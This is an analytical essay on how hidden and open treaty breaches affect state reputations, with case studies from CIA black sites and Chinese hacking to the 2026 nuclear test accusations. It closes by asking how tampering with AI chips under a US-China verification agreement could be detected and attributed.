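The clearest loss of trust concerned flights. In 2004 the Irish prime minister, Bertie Ahern, defended American use of Shannon Airport to his parliament, relying on American assurances that no prisoners passed through it. He asked two visiting senators, "Am I all right on this?" Johnson and colleagues found no evidence that prisoners were on board at Shannon. British ministers had repeated similar assurances for years, but in February 2008 the foreign secretary had to apologise to Parliament after Washington admitted that two flights carrying prisoners had stopped on Diego Garcia, a British island with an American base. That year Britain began to require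 the US embassy to request permission before landing military planes.

This was a reputational cost in the strict sense, because the British no longer relied on an American assurance that had previously been enough. But the cost was small, because Britain did not close a base, Dutch troops went to Afghanistan, and the EU-US agreements on extradition and legal assistance took effect in February 2010.

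The United States also put pressure on Britain. In 2010 English judges made the government publish a summary of what American intelligence had told Britain about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident in American custody, despite Washington's warning that publication could harm intelligence sharing. In 2013 Parliament passed a law that let judges hear secret evidence in civil cases, partly to reassure the Americans. So Britain ended up repairing its own reputation for keeping secrets, roughly as Downs and Jones would expect of the partner that needs the relationship more.

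### Partners in court

The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear cases against the United States, which is not a party to the European convention, but it can hear cases against member states that helped the CIA. Johnson and colleagues count 54 governments that assisted the agency. The court's *Secret detention sites* (2024) lists judgments against Macedonia in 2012, Poland in 2014, Italy in 2016, Romania and Lithuania in 2018, and Lithuania again in January 2024. In several of these cases the court had no access to the prisoner, so it relied heavily on evidence the United States had published itself, in the Senate's December 2014 report on the CIA.

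Lithuania lost a third case on 7 July 2026, over Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri's detention for more than five months in 2005 and 2006. It must pay him 30,000 euros in damages and 10,000 in costs, according to LRT's *Lithuania ordered to compensate Guantanamo detainee in CIA black site case* (2026). The court also told Lithuania to ask Washington for an assurance that he would not be executed. A week later, the Lithuanian president still doubted that the CIA prison had existed, according to LRT's *Lithuanian president says he doesn’t believe CIA prison operated near Vilnius* (2026). The justice ministry still promised to comply with the ruling.

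The sums are trivial for a state, but the rulings give governments a reason to refuse the next secret American request even if they fully trust Washington. Any refusals would probably stay secret too, so it is hard to know how much they have harmed the United States.

### China's promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, so the theft of about 21 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, discovered that year, would not have broken it. To prove a breach, an accuser had to show that hackers had taken business secrets, that the Chinese government was behind them or knowingly helped, and that the purpose was commercial. The two presidents agreed on regular talks,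 but not on inspections or penalties.

At first the hacking seemed to decline. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that the break-ins it detected from groups based in China had fallen by about 90% in two years, though it could have missed some. But the decline had begun in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. Washington had charged five Chinese army officers with commercial hacking in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the army and cracking down on corruption, which may have stopped some officers from hacking for private clients. The pledge may have helped, but the timing makes it hard to say how much.

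By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a National Security Agency official, was saying publicly that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. In December the United States charged two Chinese men with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and using that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. It alleged that the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan supported the accusation, and both Britain and the United States said that China had broken its word. According to the indictment, the campaign began in 2014, so some of the hacking may have continued throughout the supposed lull.

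A larger group accused China in July 2021, after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system. The United States blamed hackers tied to China's Ministry of State Security. The European Union said the attacks had come from Chinese territory and urged China to act against them, while NATO acknowledged its members' statements. None of them announced sanctions over the attacks that day.

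China's foreign ministry denied the charges both times, calling them fabricated in 2018 and groundless in 2021, and accused the United States of hacking on a larger scale. That accusation had some force with American allies after documents leaked in 2013 showed how extensively American agencies spied on them, but the documents did not show that China had kept its promise.

### What the accusations changed

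The most expensive consequence for China, the tariffs that the Trump administration began to impose in July 2018, came before the first joint accusation. The administration gave four reasons for them: commercial hacking, pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, unfair licensing rules, and state-backed purchases of foreign companies. The tariffs were retaliation. American importers and consumers bore much of the expense, and Washington might well have imposed them without the hacking.

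The two governments still signed a trade agreement in January 2020. China again promised to act against the theft of trade secrets, including theft by "electronic intrusions", but this time either side could impose penalties by itself if talks over a complaint failed. Mattes found that allies write stricter terms for partners with a bad record, and the penalty clause looks like a similar response. But the penalties covered the whole agreement, including Chinese purchases of American goods, so the broken pledge can't be the only reason for them.

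Other accusers hardly changed their trade policy. Australia, Japan and New Zealand, which had backed the United States in 2018, signed a regional trade agreement with China in November 2020. The European Union reached an investment agreement in principle with China that December. The European Parliament froze it in May 2021 because China had sanctioned some of the Parliament's members in a dispute over human rights in Xinjiang.

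The link is also weak in technology policy, where governments feared what China could do with the technology whether or not it had broken a promise. Australia barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks in August 2018, before the joint accusation. In December 2018 Britain accused China of breaking its word, but in January 2020 it decided to let Huawei build a limited part of its network. It reversed that decision in July, after American sanctions had disrupted Huawei's supply of chips. When the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, it gave military uses and human rights as its main reasons.

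In December 2024, the United States and China renewed an old science agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. This outcome is closer to what the theory predicts, but rivalry explains the narrower terms at least as well as doubt that China would keep its commitments.

Guzman's thresholds may explain the mild reaction. Four days after the pledge, a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether he was optimistic that it would end Chinese hacking, and he answered no. If other governments shared his doubts, they learned little new about Chinese promises from the 2018 accusations.

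### The open withdrawal from the Iran deal

The United States withdrew openly from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, when President Trump announced that it would leave and restore its sanctions. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran had limited its nuclear work and other governments had lifted many sanctions. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, apart from small excesses of heavy water that it corrected. Trump objected mainly to what the deal omitted, such as Iran's missiles, and to the expiry dates of its limits.

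Britain, France and Germany opposed the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal but could do little about it. The European Union forbade its companies to obey the American sanctions, but many left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. A special payment channel for trade with Iran completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year, then responded in kind by exceeding them in steps.

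Washington lost more at the UN Security Council. In August 2020 it asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. It then claimed the right to restore all UN sanctions as an original participant in the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the 15 members rejected the claim because the United States had left the deal. Washington had lost a legal right rather than trust, though its isolation made the loss harder to repair.

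The reputational cost appeared when President Biden tried to restore the deal in 2021. Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and Biden could not give one. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, which he did not have, and a president can often withdraw from a treaty too. This was an example of the case Brewster describes, in which outsiders attribute a fault to a country's constitution rather than to one government.

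Some invented numbers show what the missing guarantee was worth. Suppose sanctions relief is worth 10 a year to Iran over ten years, and Iran thinks there is an even chance that a new president will end it after the third year. The offer is then worth

30 + 0.5 × 70 = 65

instead of 100. Washington has to add 35 in other benefits, or accept fewer limits on Iran. These odds are not outlandish, since the original relief had lasted less than two and a half years.

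Iran looked for substitutes that did not depend on an American promise. One was to keep its advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in sealed storage instead of destroying them, so that it could restart quickly if the United States left. For Washington, this meant that the limit on Iran was easier to reverse, which is one of the signs of lost credibility in negotiations. The demand for guarantees was also a useful bargaining position, and the talks also stalled in 2022 because Iran insisted that inspectors close an inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites.

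In March 2015, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in a letter that the next president could revoke the deal "with the stroke of a pen". On Guzman's theory, an expected breach should do little damage, but here the damage was considerable. Perhaps Iran had thought the senators' threat possible but not likely. The withdrawal also took away benefits for which Iran had already made concessions, so its negotiators experienced the loss directly. Schmidt considers such direct experience more important than a general reputation.

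There was less sign of damage elsewhere. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, met Trump and signed a joint statement with him five weeks after the withdrawal. When the United States and Iran resumed negotiations in 2025, Iran again asked for guarantees that sanctions relief would last. Israel attacked Iran that June, two days before a planned round of talks, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iranian officials then wanted an assurance that nobody would attack them during negotiations. Because Iran's later demands reflect fear of attack as well as distrust of American promises, they are not evidence of the withdrawal's effect alone.

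### Allies hedge against Washington

From 2025, the United States' open breaches were against its own allies. Trump imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico despite the trade agreement he had signed with them in his first term. He also refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO ally. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him over Greenland, before backing down.

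| Poll | Finding |
|---|---|
| Lowy Institute, Australia, 2025 | 36% trusted the United States to act responsibly, down from 56% a year earlier, but 80% still called the alliance important to Australia's security |
| Pew Research Center, Canada, 2025 | 59% named the United States as the greatest threat to their country, and 55% named it as the most important ally |
| European Council on Foreign Relations, EU countries, published January 2026 | 16% saw the United States as an ally |

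Respondents were judging Trump and his policies as a whole, so these numbers measure more than a reputation for compliance. The Australian result is the most informative because most people there still valued an alliance with a government they no longer trusted.

Several governments did change their policies. Canada ordered a review of its purchase of 88 American F-35 fighters in March 2025, and in December it agreed to join the European Union's 150-billion-euro loan fund for buying weapons. The fund generally limits parts from outside Europe to 35% of a weapon's cost. Britain and France agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, in return for lower Chinese tariffs on its farm goods. Canada had joined both public accusations of Chinese hacking, but it made this deal to reduce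 its dependence on the United States.

Hedging has limits. Denmark chose a French-Italian air defence system over the American Patriot in September 2025, but a month later it announced that it would buy 16 more American F-35s. The European Union, Japan and South Korea accepted worse trade terms with Washington in 2025. South Korea accepted a 15% tariff and promised $350 billion in investment even though it already had a free trade agreement with the United States. Its government could hardly have thought American trade promises were reliable, but it needed American protection and customers. European states also had other reasons to arm, since Russia was at war nearby and Trump was demanding that they spend more.

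In October 2025 the heads of the Dutch intelligence services said they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States. In November CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. The US secretary of state disputed the report. If the report was right, British officials were avoiding complicity, as British soldiers had in Basra 20 years earlier.

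### Hidden and open breaches

The hidden breaches caused limited losses. Secret US prisons led to some delays, stricter rules on flights and several convictions of US partners. China's hacking contributed to tariffs and perhaps to stricter terms in one trade agreement. Iran's demand for guarantees and allies' search for other suppliers followed open breaches.

Openness itself may not make a breach more damaging, however. Allies had not been the victims of the CIA's prisons, whereas Canada paid the tariffs and Denmark faced a claim on its territory. The open breaches also left no doubt about who was responsible or whether the president supported the policy. A secret programme can look like the work of one agency, and allies who want to believe that can wait for the next government. Canada and Denmark could not reassure themselves that way in 2025, because Trump had returned to office after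 four years under a president who had tried to repair the damage from his first term.

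## When governments publish evidence and who believes it

A secret treaty violation can't damage a state's reputation until someone reveals it and others believe the evidence. Open violations, such as American tariffs on Canada, need no such proof. Often only a rival's intelligence service knows enough to reveal a secret violation, and the service may prefer to keep quiet.

### Reasons to stay silent

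Publishing evidence can show a violator how to hide better. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*, because the accuser gains by incriminating the violator but loses if the violator adapts. In October 1962 President Kennedy published aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. The photographs rallied support for him and showed that Moscow had broken a pledge not to put offensive weapons in the Americas. An internal CIA memorandum from the following March included the complaint that "the Soviets will know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future." The loss is smaller if the violator already knows about the satellite overhead or can't afford to move its work underground. The same worry probably helped delay the public evidence on Russia's 9M729 missile.

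Keeping evidence private can also protect a negotiation. Bush and Thatcher raised the Soviet biological weapons program with Gorbachev privately while they needed his consent to German reunification.

*The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) examines a less obvious motive for withholding evidence, the fear that publicity will make cheating spread. Governments obey a rule partly because they think almost all others do and that breaking it would disgrace them. If they learn that many others cheat, they expect less harm to their own reputations and may cheat too. Carnegie and Carson call this the pessimism mechanism. A violation may also frighten a neighbour into arming, which they call the threat mechanism. The pessimism mechanism could weaken reputation as a deterrent, because each exposure could reduce the reputational damage from the next breach.

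Carnegie and Carson's formal model has an enforcer that can see a violation, a violator, and another state that must decide whether to break the rule too. The enforcer hides the violation only if the violator won't give way under pressure and the other state would break the rule if it knew. Otherwise it publishes, because hiding a violation has its own disadvantages and the secret may come out later. They tested the model on 13 secret nuclear weapons programmes, relying heavily on declassified American documents.

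| | Washington expected the violator to give way | Washington expected it to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Algeria, Libya: publicised | Argentina, Brazil: publicised |
| High risk that others would follow | North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq after 1990: publicised | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990: concealed |

By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, thought no Israeli prime minister could give it up. Officials feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or bombs of their own, and that countries outside the region would be less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself," Kissinger wrote that summer. In September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda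 Meir, agreed to keep the weapons secret. The New York Times reported on them in 1970, but American officials had expected leaks and hoped enough doubt would remain to hold other countries back for five or ten years.

South Korea's programme alarmed Washington just as much in 1975, but Seoul depended on American protection, trade and loans. American officials talked privately to the countries that might sell South Korea nuclear equipment and leaked the story to newspapers. Seoul suspended the programme in December 1976.

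All 13 cases fit the theory, but this depends partly on Carnegie and Carson's judgments about what American officials expected. They count private briefings of other governments as publicity, so some publicised cases involved much less exposure than a treaty violator would fear. They accept that Washington had several reasons to shield Pakistan, but a wish to protect allies can't explain the whole pattern because India and Iraq were not American allies.

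None of the 13 violators was a great power. Great powers are harder to pressure, so the model predicts silence about their breaches whenever others might copy them. The model also explains why Washington could safely publicise the Krasnoyarsk radar: the treaty bound only the two superpowers, and the United States did not want to build a forbidden radar of its own.

Concealment has a long-term cost, because other states may stop taking silence as good news. Suppose Corland thinks there is a 20% chance that Arland is cheating, and that Borland would detect cheating nine times in ten. If Borland always publishes what it finds, its silence lowers Corland's estimate to

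0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80) = 2.4%

where 0.02 is the chance that Arland cheats undetected and 0.80 the chance that it complies. If Borland hides half of what it finds, its silence lowers the estimate only to about 12%. A nervous neighbour might then arm against a violation that never happened.

### Evidence in a vault

Carnegie and Carson argue that the remedy for the disclosure dilemma is an international body that can keep intelligence secret. Such a body can study a secret photograph, ask to visit the site and announce a finding without releasing the picture. Scholars usually value international bodies for spreading information rather than protecting it.

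Until 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, was poorly equipped to detect hidden nuclear work. It visited only sites that governments had declared and had never made a special inspection of a suspect one. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the agency, compared it to "a beat cop with a blindfold" when it faced regimes that hid their work. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, gathered data on the intelligence that governments gave the agency and found that stronger protection of secrets led to more sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities. But the agency also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, so it is hard to be sure how much the protection contributed.

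One drawback of the vault is that governments with good intelligence decide what to put in it, which gives them a quiet influence over whom the body investigates. Another is that outsiders have to trust the body's judgement, because they never see the evidence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, warns that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the agencies and the international body, but considers it critical to effective verification.

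Many governments would prefer a neutral finding to trusting the accuser. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* points out that many countries lack the means to monitor treaties themselves and must rely on international organisations. The INF Treaty had only a joint American and Russian commission, so when the two disagreed about the 9M729 missile, other states had no neutral finding to consult.

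### Yellow rain

Without a neutral finding, outsiders have to consider how often the accuser has been wrong. Suppose Corland again starts from a 20% chance that Arland is cheating, and Borland would accuse a guilty Arland nine times in ten. If Borland would accuse an innocent Arland once in ten, its accusation raises Corland's estimate to 69%. If Borland would accuse an innocent Arland half the time, because it is careless or wants an excuse, the accusation raises the estimate only to 31%.

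The United States damaged its record in this way on 13 September 1981, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in a speech in West Berlin that there was physical evidence of fungal poisons in Southeast Asia. He accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical weapons there. Refugees from Laos, mostly from the Hmong minority, had described aircraft spraying a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people vomit blood. According to *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001), the previous administration had already protested to Moscow about chemical attacks. In December 1980 the UN General Assembly had voted 78 to 17, with 36 abstentions, to investigate. Many governments were therefore willing to take the charge seriously at first.

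Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson (1987) used declassified papers in *Yellow Rain* to reconstruct what Haig knew. His only physical evidence was one leaf and stem sample from Cambodia, in which one laboratory had reported the poisons. Army medical intelligence staff thought it "ill-advised" to publish before anyone had confirmed the result, but the State Department wanted to appear on top of the news.

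In January 1982 a British government scientist examined some yellow rain under an ordinary microscope and found that it was almost entirely pollen. Scientists in Thailand and Canada independently found the same thing, and defence laboratories in Australia, France and Sweden confirmed it. American officials answered that the Soviets had added the pollen on purpose. Thomas Seeley, an American bee expert, suggested more simply that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched bees in Thailand fly too high for people to notice and cover an acre or more with yellow spots. The US Army meanwhile tested more than 80 samples from the alleged attacks and found no fungal poisons in those from Laos and Cambodia, including a powder in which the first laboratory had reported large amounts.

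The US government had not withdrawn the charge by 2001, when Tucker still regarded the affair as a mystery. Katz and Singer later re-examined the declassified evidence in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?* and thought it strongly, though not conclusively, supported some use of chemical or biological weapons. The bees account for the yellow spots but not necessarily for every death the refugees reported. But Haig had staked American credibility on laboratory evidence that his allies' scientists contradicted. The UN's experts could not settle the matter because the governments concerned did not let them into the sites of the alleged attacks.

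Roberts writes that the affair led many American friends and allies to conclude that Washington "could not be trusted to keep the evidence straight." He found similar doubts in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration accused Iran of secret weapons programmes and bombed a Sudanese factory that it linked to chemical weapons. He adds that other governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in a punishment. The Soviet Union, which did have a biological weapons programme, may have benefited most, because the bad evidence about Laos made it easier to doubt the better evidence about Sverdlovsk. Even Meselson, who correctly traced the yellow rain in Laos to bees, was wrong for years about the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

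### Iraq in 2003

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding biological and chemical weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. He played intercepted telephone calls, showed satellite images, and described mobile laboratories for making germs. This was far more evidence than Haig had offered, and Iraq's long record of obstructing inspectors made his claims plausible.

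UN inspectors were in Iraq at the time and could check some of Powell's evidence. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Council nine days later that trucks in one set of Powell's pictures could have been on routine business. In March ElBaradei reported that the aluminium tubes Powell had linked to uranium enrichment were probably not meant for it. He also reported that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger, which President Bush had alleged, were forgeries. The United States, Britain and Spain dropped a resolution authorising force because they could not win enough support for it. The invasion began on 20 March.

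American investigators later found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its weapons in 1991. The account of the mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany. The CIA had not questioned him before the war, and he admitted in 2011 that he had lied. A presidential commission judged in 2005 that the harm to American credibility would take years to undo.

The clearest sign of that harm came in August 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The British and American governments published assessments blaming the Syrian government. Prime Minister David Cameron conceded that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion, and the House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action. Many members also feared another war, so distrust was not the only reason for the result. UN inspectors confirmed in September that sarin had been used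 on a large scale, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it.

After the intelligence failures over Iraq, governments could still make accusations that others believed. In March 2018 Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury, and more than 20 governments expelled Russian diplomats before the international chemical weapons inspectors had reported. Britain had shared intelligence with them privately, and expelling a few diplomats was much less risky than joining a war. In February 2022, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned the Security Council that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, he acknowledged the earlier failures and said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. The invasion a week later proved him right and presumably restored some trust in American intelligence.

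### Accusations of secret nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids any nuclear explosion, however small. It has not entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Signatories still have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. According to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), the five permanent members of the Security Council declared in 2016 that any nuclear test explosion would defeat that purpose.

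In late October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he soon claimed, without offering evidence, that Russia and China were testing in secret. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency had already said in 2019 that Russia was probably not keeping to the test ban.

The administration made a more specific charge against China on 6 February 2026. An American official told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared others with yields of hundreds of tons. He said China had muffled its explosions by setting them off in large underground cavities, a method called decoupling. On 17 February another official added that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's old test site, and argued that it was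 almost certainly an explosion.

That station belongs to the monitoring network of the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, so other governments could examine the same recording. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, had first said the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. After the second American statement, he reported two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, and said these data alone could not establish their cause.

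A common formula for explosions in hard rock shows why the recording settles so little:

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT)

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of about five tonnes. Decoupling can weaken the signal by a factor of roughly 70, so a muffled explosion of nearly 400 tonnes could produce the same magnitude, which would fit the American claim. An ordinary chemical explosion or a small earthquake might also produce it.

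Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in the autumn of 2026 that the network can detect a blast of 500 tonnes anywhere in the world, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. It will become more sensitive, but it will never detect explosions with yields close to zero. Inspectors can visit a suspicious site under the treaty only once it is in force. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing such an inspection in Namibia when he spoke.

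China called the charge groundless and accused Washington of looking for an excuse to test. Russia also denied testing and, according to Kommersant, warned that it would test if the United States did.

Outsiders worried at least as much about what Washington might do next. Floyd feared that a test by any major nuclear power would set off a "domino effect". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, spoke at a briefing co-organised by Austria in October 2026. In the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), he said that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations and that data from the CTBTO and other civilian networks were inconclusive. There is little sign that any government has cut back its dealings with China or Russia over the accusations. In November, Trump agreed with Xi and Putin to hold talks on nuclear risks.

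In Carnegie and Carson's model, the state that exposes a violation wants to preserve the rule, but Trump used the accusation to argue for breaking the moratorium himself. This gives other governments a reason to discount the accusation, even if it is true.

### What persuades outsiders

Evidence persuades outsiders most easily when they can check it themselves. Haig's case began to weaken once allied scientists could examine samples under a microscope. Outsiders could also check the Lop Nur recording, but it was too faint for them to answer the question. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary technical measures at their old test sites before the treaty enters into force, which would give outsiders better evidence to examine.

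An impartial body helps most when it can collect its own evidence. Blix and ElBaradei could send inspectors to Iraqi sites. The UN's experts on yellow rain had to work largely from outside the affected countries, and Floyd has only his sensors. If an impartial body reports that it can't tell whether a violation occurred, the accused government benefits, whether or not it is guilty.

Governments also consider the consequences of believing an accusation. After Salisbury, believing Britain meant expelling a few Russian diplomats. In 2003, believing the American claims about Iraq meant supporting an invasion. In 2026, believing the American accusation against China might have strengthened the case for American nuclear tests, which most governments did not want. Kimball argued that even if China had tested, "two nuclear wrongs don't make a right". Governments that accept his argument can believe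 the evidence against China without supporting an American test.

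## What public evidence of chip tampering would change

No published agreement between the United States and China provides for checks on AI chips, so neither government has yet made a promise about chips that the other could catch it breaking. They came closest in September 2026, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists as its seventh outcome an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The White House announced both in a fact sheet that appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Neither text mentions AI chips or inspections. According to the American text, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls it AI.

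The purpose of the incident channel is still vague. The fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A government could use the channel to complain about tampering, but neither text obliges the other government to reply. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", and foreign inspectors in American data centres would be hard to reconcile with that.

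Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models and keeps human judgment in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he announced that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In Guzman's theory, reputational damage depends partly on how clear the promise was, and a promise known mainly from one side's television interview isn't clear enough to support much of an accusation.

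Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres. If a Chinese company evades these limits, it breaks US rules, but the Chinese government has not broken a promise.

### What inspectors could show

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a simple way to check an agreement on AI chips, in which foreign inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart think governments willing to grant access could start this immediately, whereas most of the more technical methods need years of research.

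Suppose Arland and Borland sign such an agreement, and Borland's inspectors find a broken seal in one of Arland's data centres. A photograph would be easy to publish but would prove little. The inspectors can compare the seal with their own record of how they fitted it, but everyone else has to take their word for it. Seals also break when technicians move equipment. If Borland has 5,000 seals in Arland and one in a thousand breaks by accident each year, its inspectors should expect five broken seals a year even if Arland is honest. Forty broken seals in one hall would be much more suspicious. A forged replacement would be too, since accidents don't produce forgeries. But a manager who feared the blame for a breakage might also forge a seal, so a forgery shows that somebody meant to deceive the inspectors but doesn't show that the government did.

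More people could check a count of chips, because the manufacturer knows how many it sold and a neutral body could repeat the count. However, chips fail often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, faulty chips or their memory caused about half of the 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 8,000 such faults a year. Many faults don't require a new chip, but a large site will always have some chips away for repair or waiting for disposal, and some of their paperwork will probably be careless.

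A much smaller number of chips would be enough for a serious violation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the race towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at everything. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so reaching the limit would take

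10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds

on one chip, or about 700,000 hours. A thousand missing chips could do it in a month, and a large site might honestly lose track of that many.

Missing chips aren't clear evidence against a government, because people also steal and smuggle them for money. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. An inventory would show the same shortfall whether a warehouse manager had sold the chips on the side or a defence ministry had taken them for a secret project.

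Inspectors could also compare a data centre's records with what its chips actually did. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the owner keeps a register of the chips' work and outside verifiers test it, for example by repeating some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that too few hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. If a site with 10,000 chips can explain 95% of their time, a 30-day month leaves

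0.05 × 10,000 × 720 = 360,000 hours

unexplained, and two such months leave enough for a forbidden run. The innocent explanations include faulty logs and idle chips, and a company with trade secrets or a lawful military contract would have its own reasons to be vague. Only verifiers with access to confidential work could judge between these explanations, so the public would probably face two technical reports that contradict each other. The mismatch would point to a government if the site worked for one, or if several companies' records went wrong in the same way at the same time.

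A whistleblower's documents could incriminate a government most directly, because they might include an order from a ministry. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claim, and a defector ended Western governments' doubts about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Outsiders can check the names, dates and serial numbers in such documents, but they may not be able to tell whether the documents are genuine. Forged papers about uranium from Niger fooled some officials before the Iraq war. A genuine document may also describe a plan that nobody carried out. The documents would be most convincing if they led inspectors to something they could see for themselves, such as rows of missing chips in an undeclared building.

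Negotiators could reduce the attribution problem by making each government answerable for every governed chip on its territory, whoever tampers with it. Arland would then be in breach as soon as the chips went missing. That would make the accusation easier to prove but less damaging, since a government can lose control of a warehouse without having lied. Other states would learn more from what Arland did next. If it searched for the chips and let inspectors into the warehouse, it probably hadn't ordered the theft. If it refused, it might be hiding the chips, or it might have unrelated secrets in the building.

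### What would follow detection

Scher and Thiergart deliberately leave enforcement out of their report. They ask how the American and Chinese governments could verify each other's compliance, and they assume that well-funded states will try to defeat the checks. Their report stops at about the point Iklé took up in 1961, when he asked what happens after a violation is detected.

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement goes further. The United States and China would lead a coalition through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored building. This limit is strict, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to complete a forbidden training run. To persuade other countries to join, the coalition would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure. It could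 also impose sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

Reputation has almost no role in these plans. Their sanctions and visa bans are forms of retaliation, and the disruption they propose could go as far as force. Scher and colleagues make verification central because they expect the parties to distrust each other, and by Guzman's reasoning, a government that nobody trusted beforehand has little reputation to lose.

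These measures would work best against a third country while the United States and China cooperated. If one of those two were the violator, the other would have to act without its main partner, and the violator would still sit on the Executive Council. The injured state could respond in kind by resuming its own training. In most arms agreements, that would at least restore the old balance. But Scher and colleagues think racing towards superintelligence could lead to human extinction. A government that agreed with them would endanger itself by resuming training, and a violator that took the risk less seriously might not believe its threat to do so.

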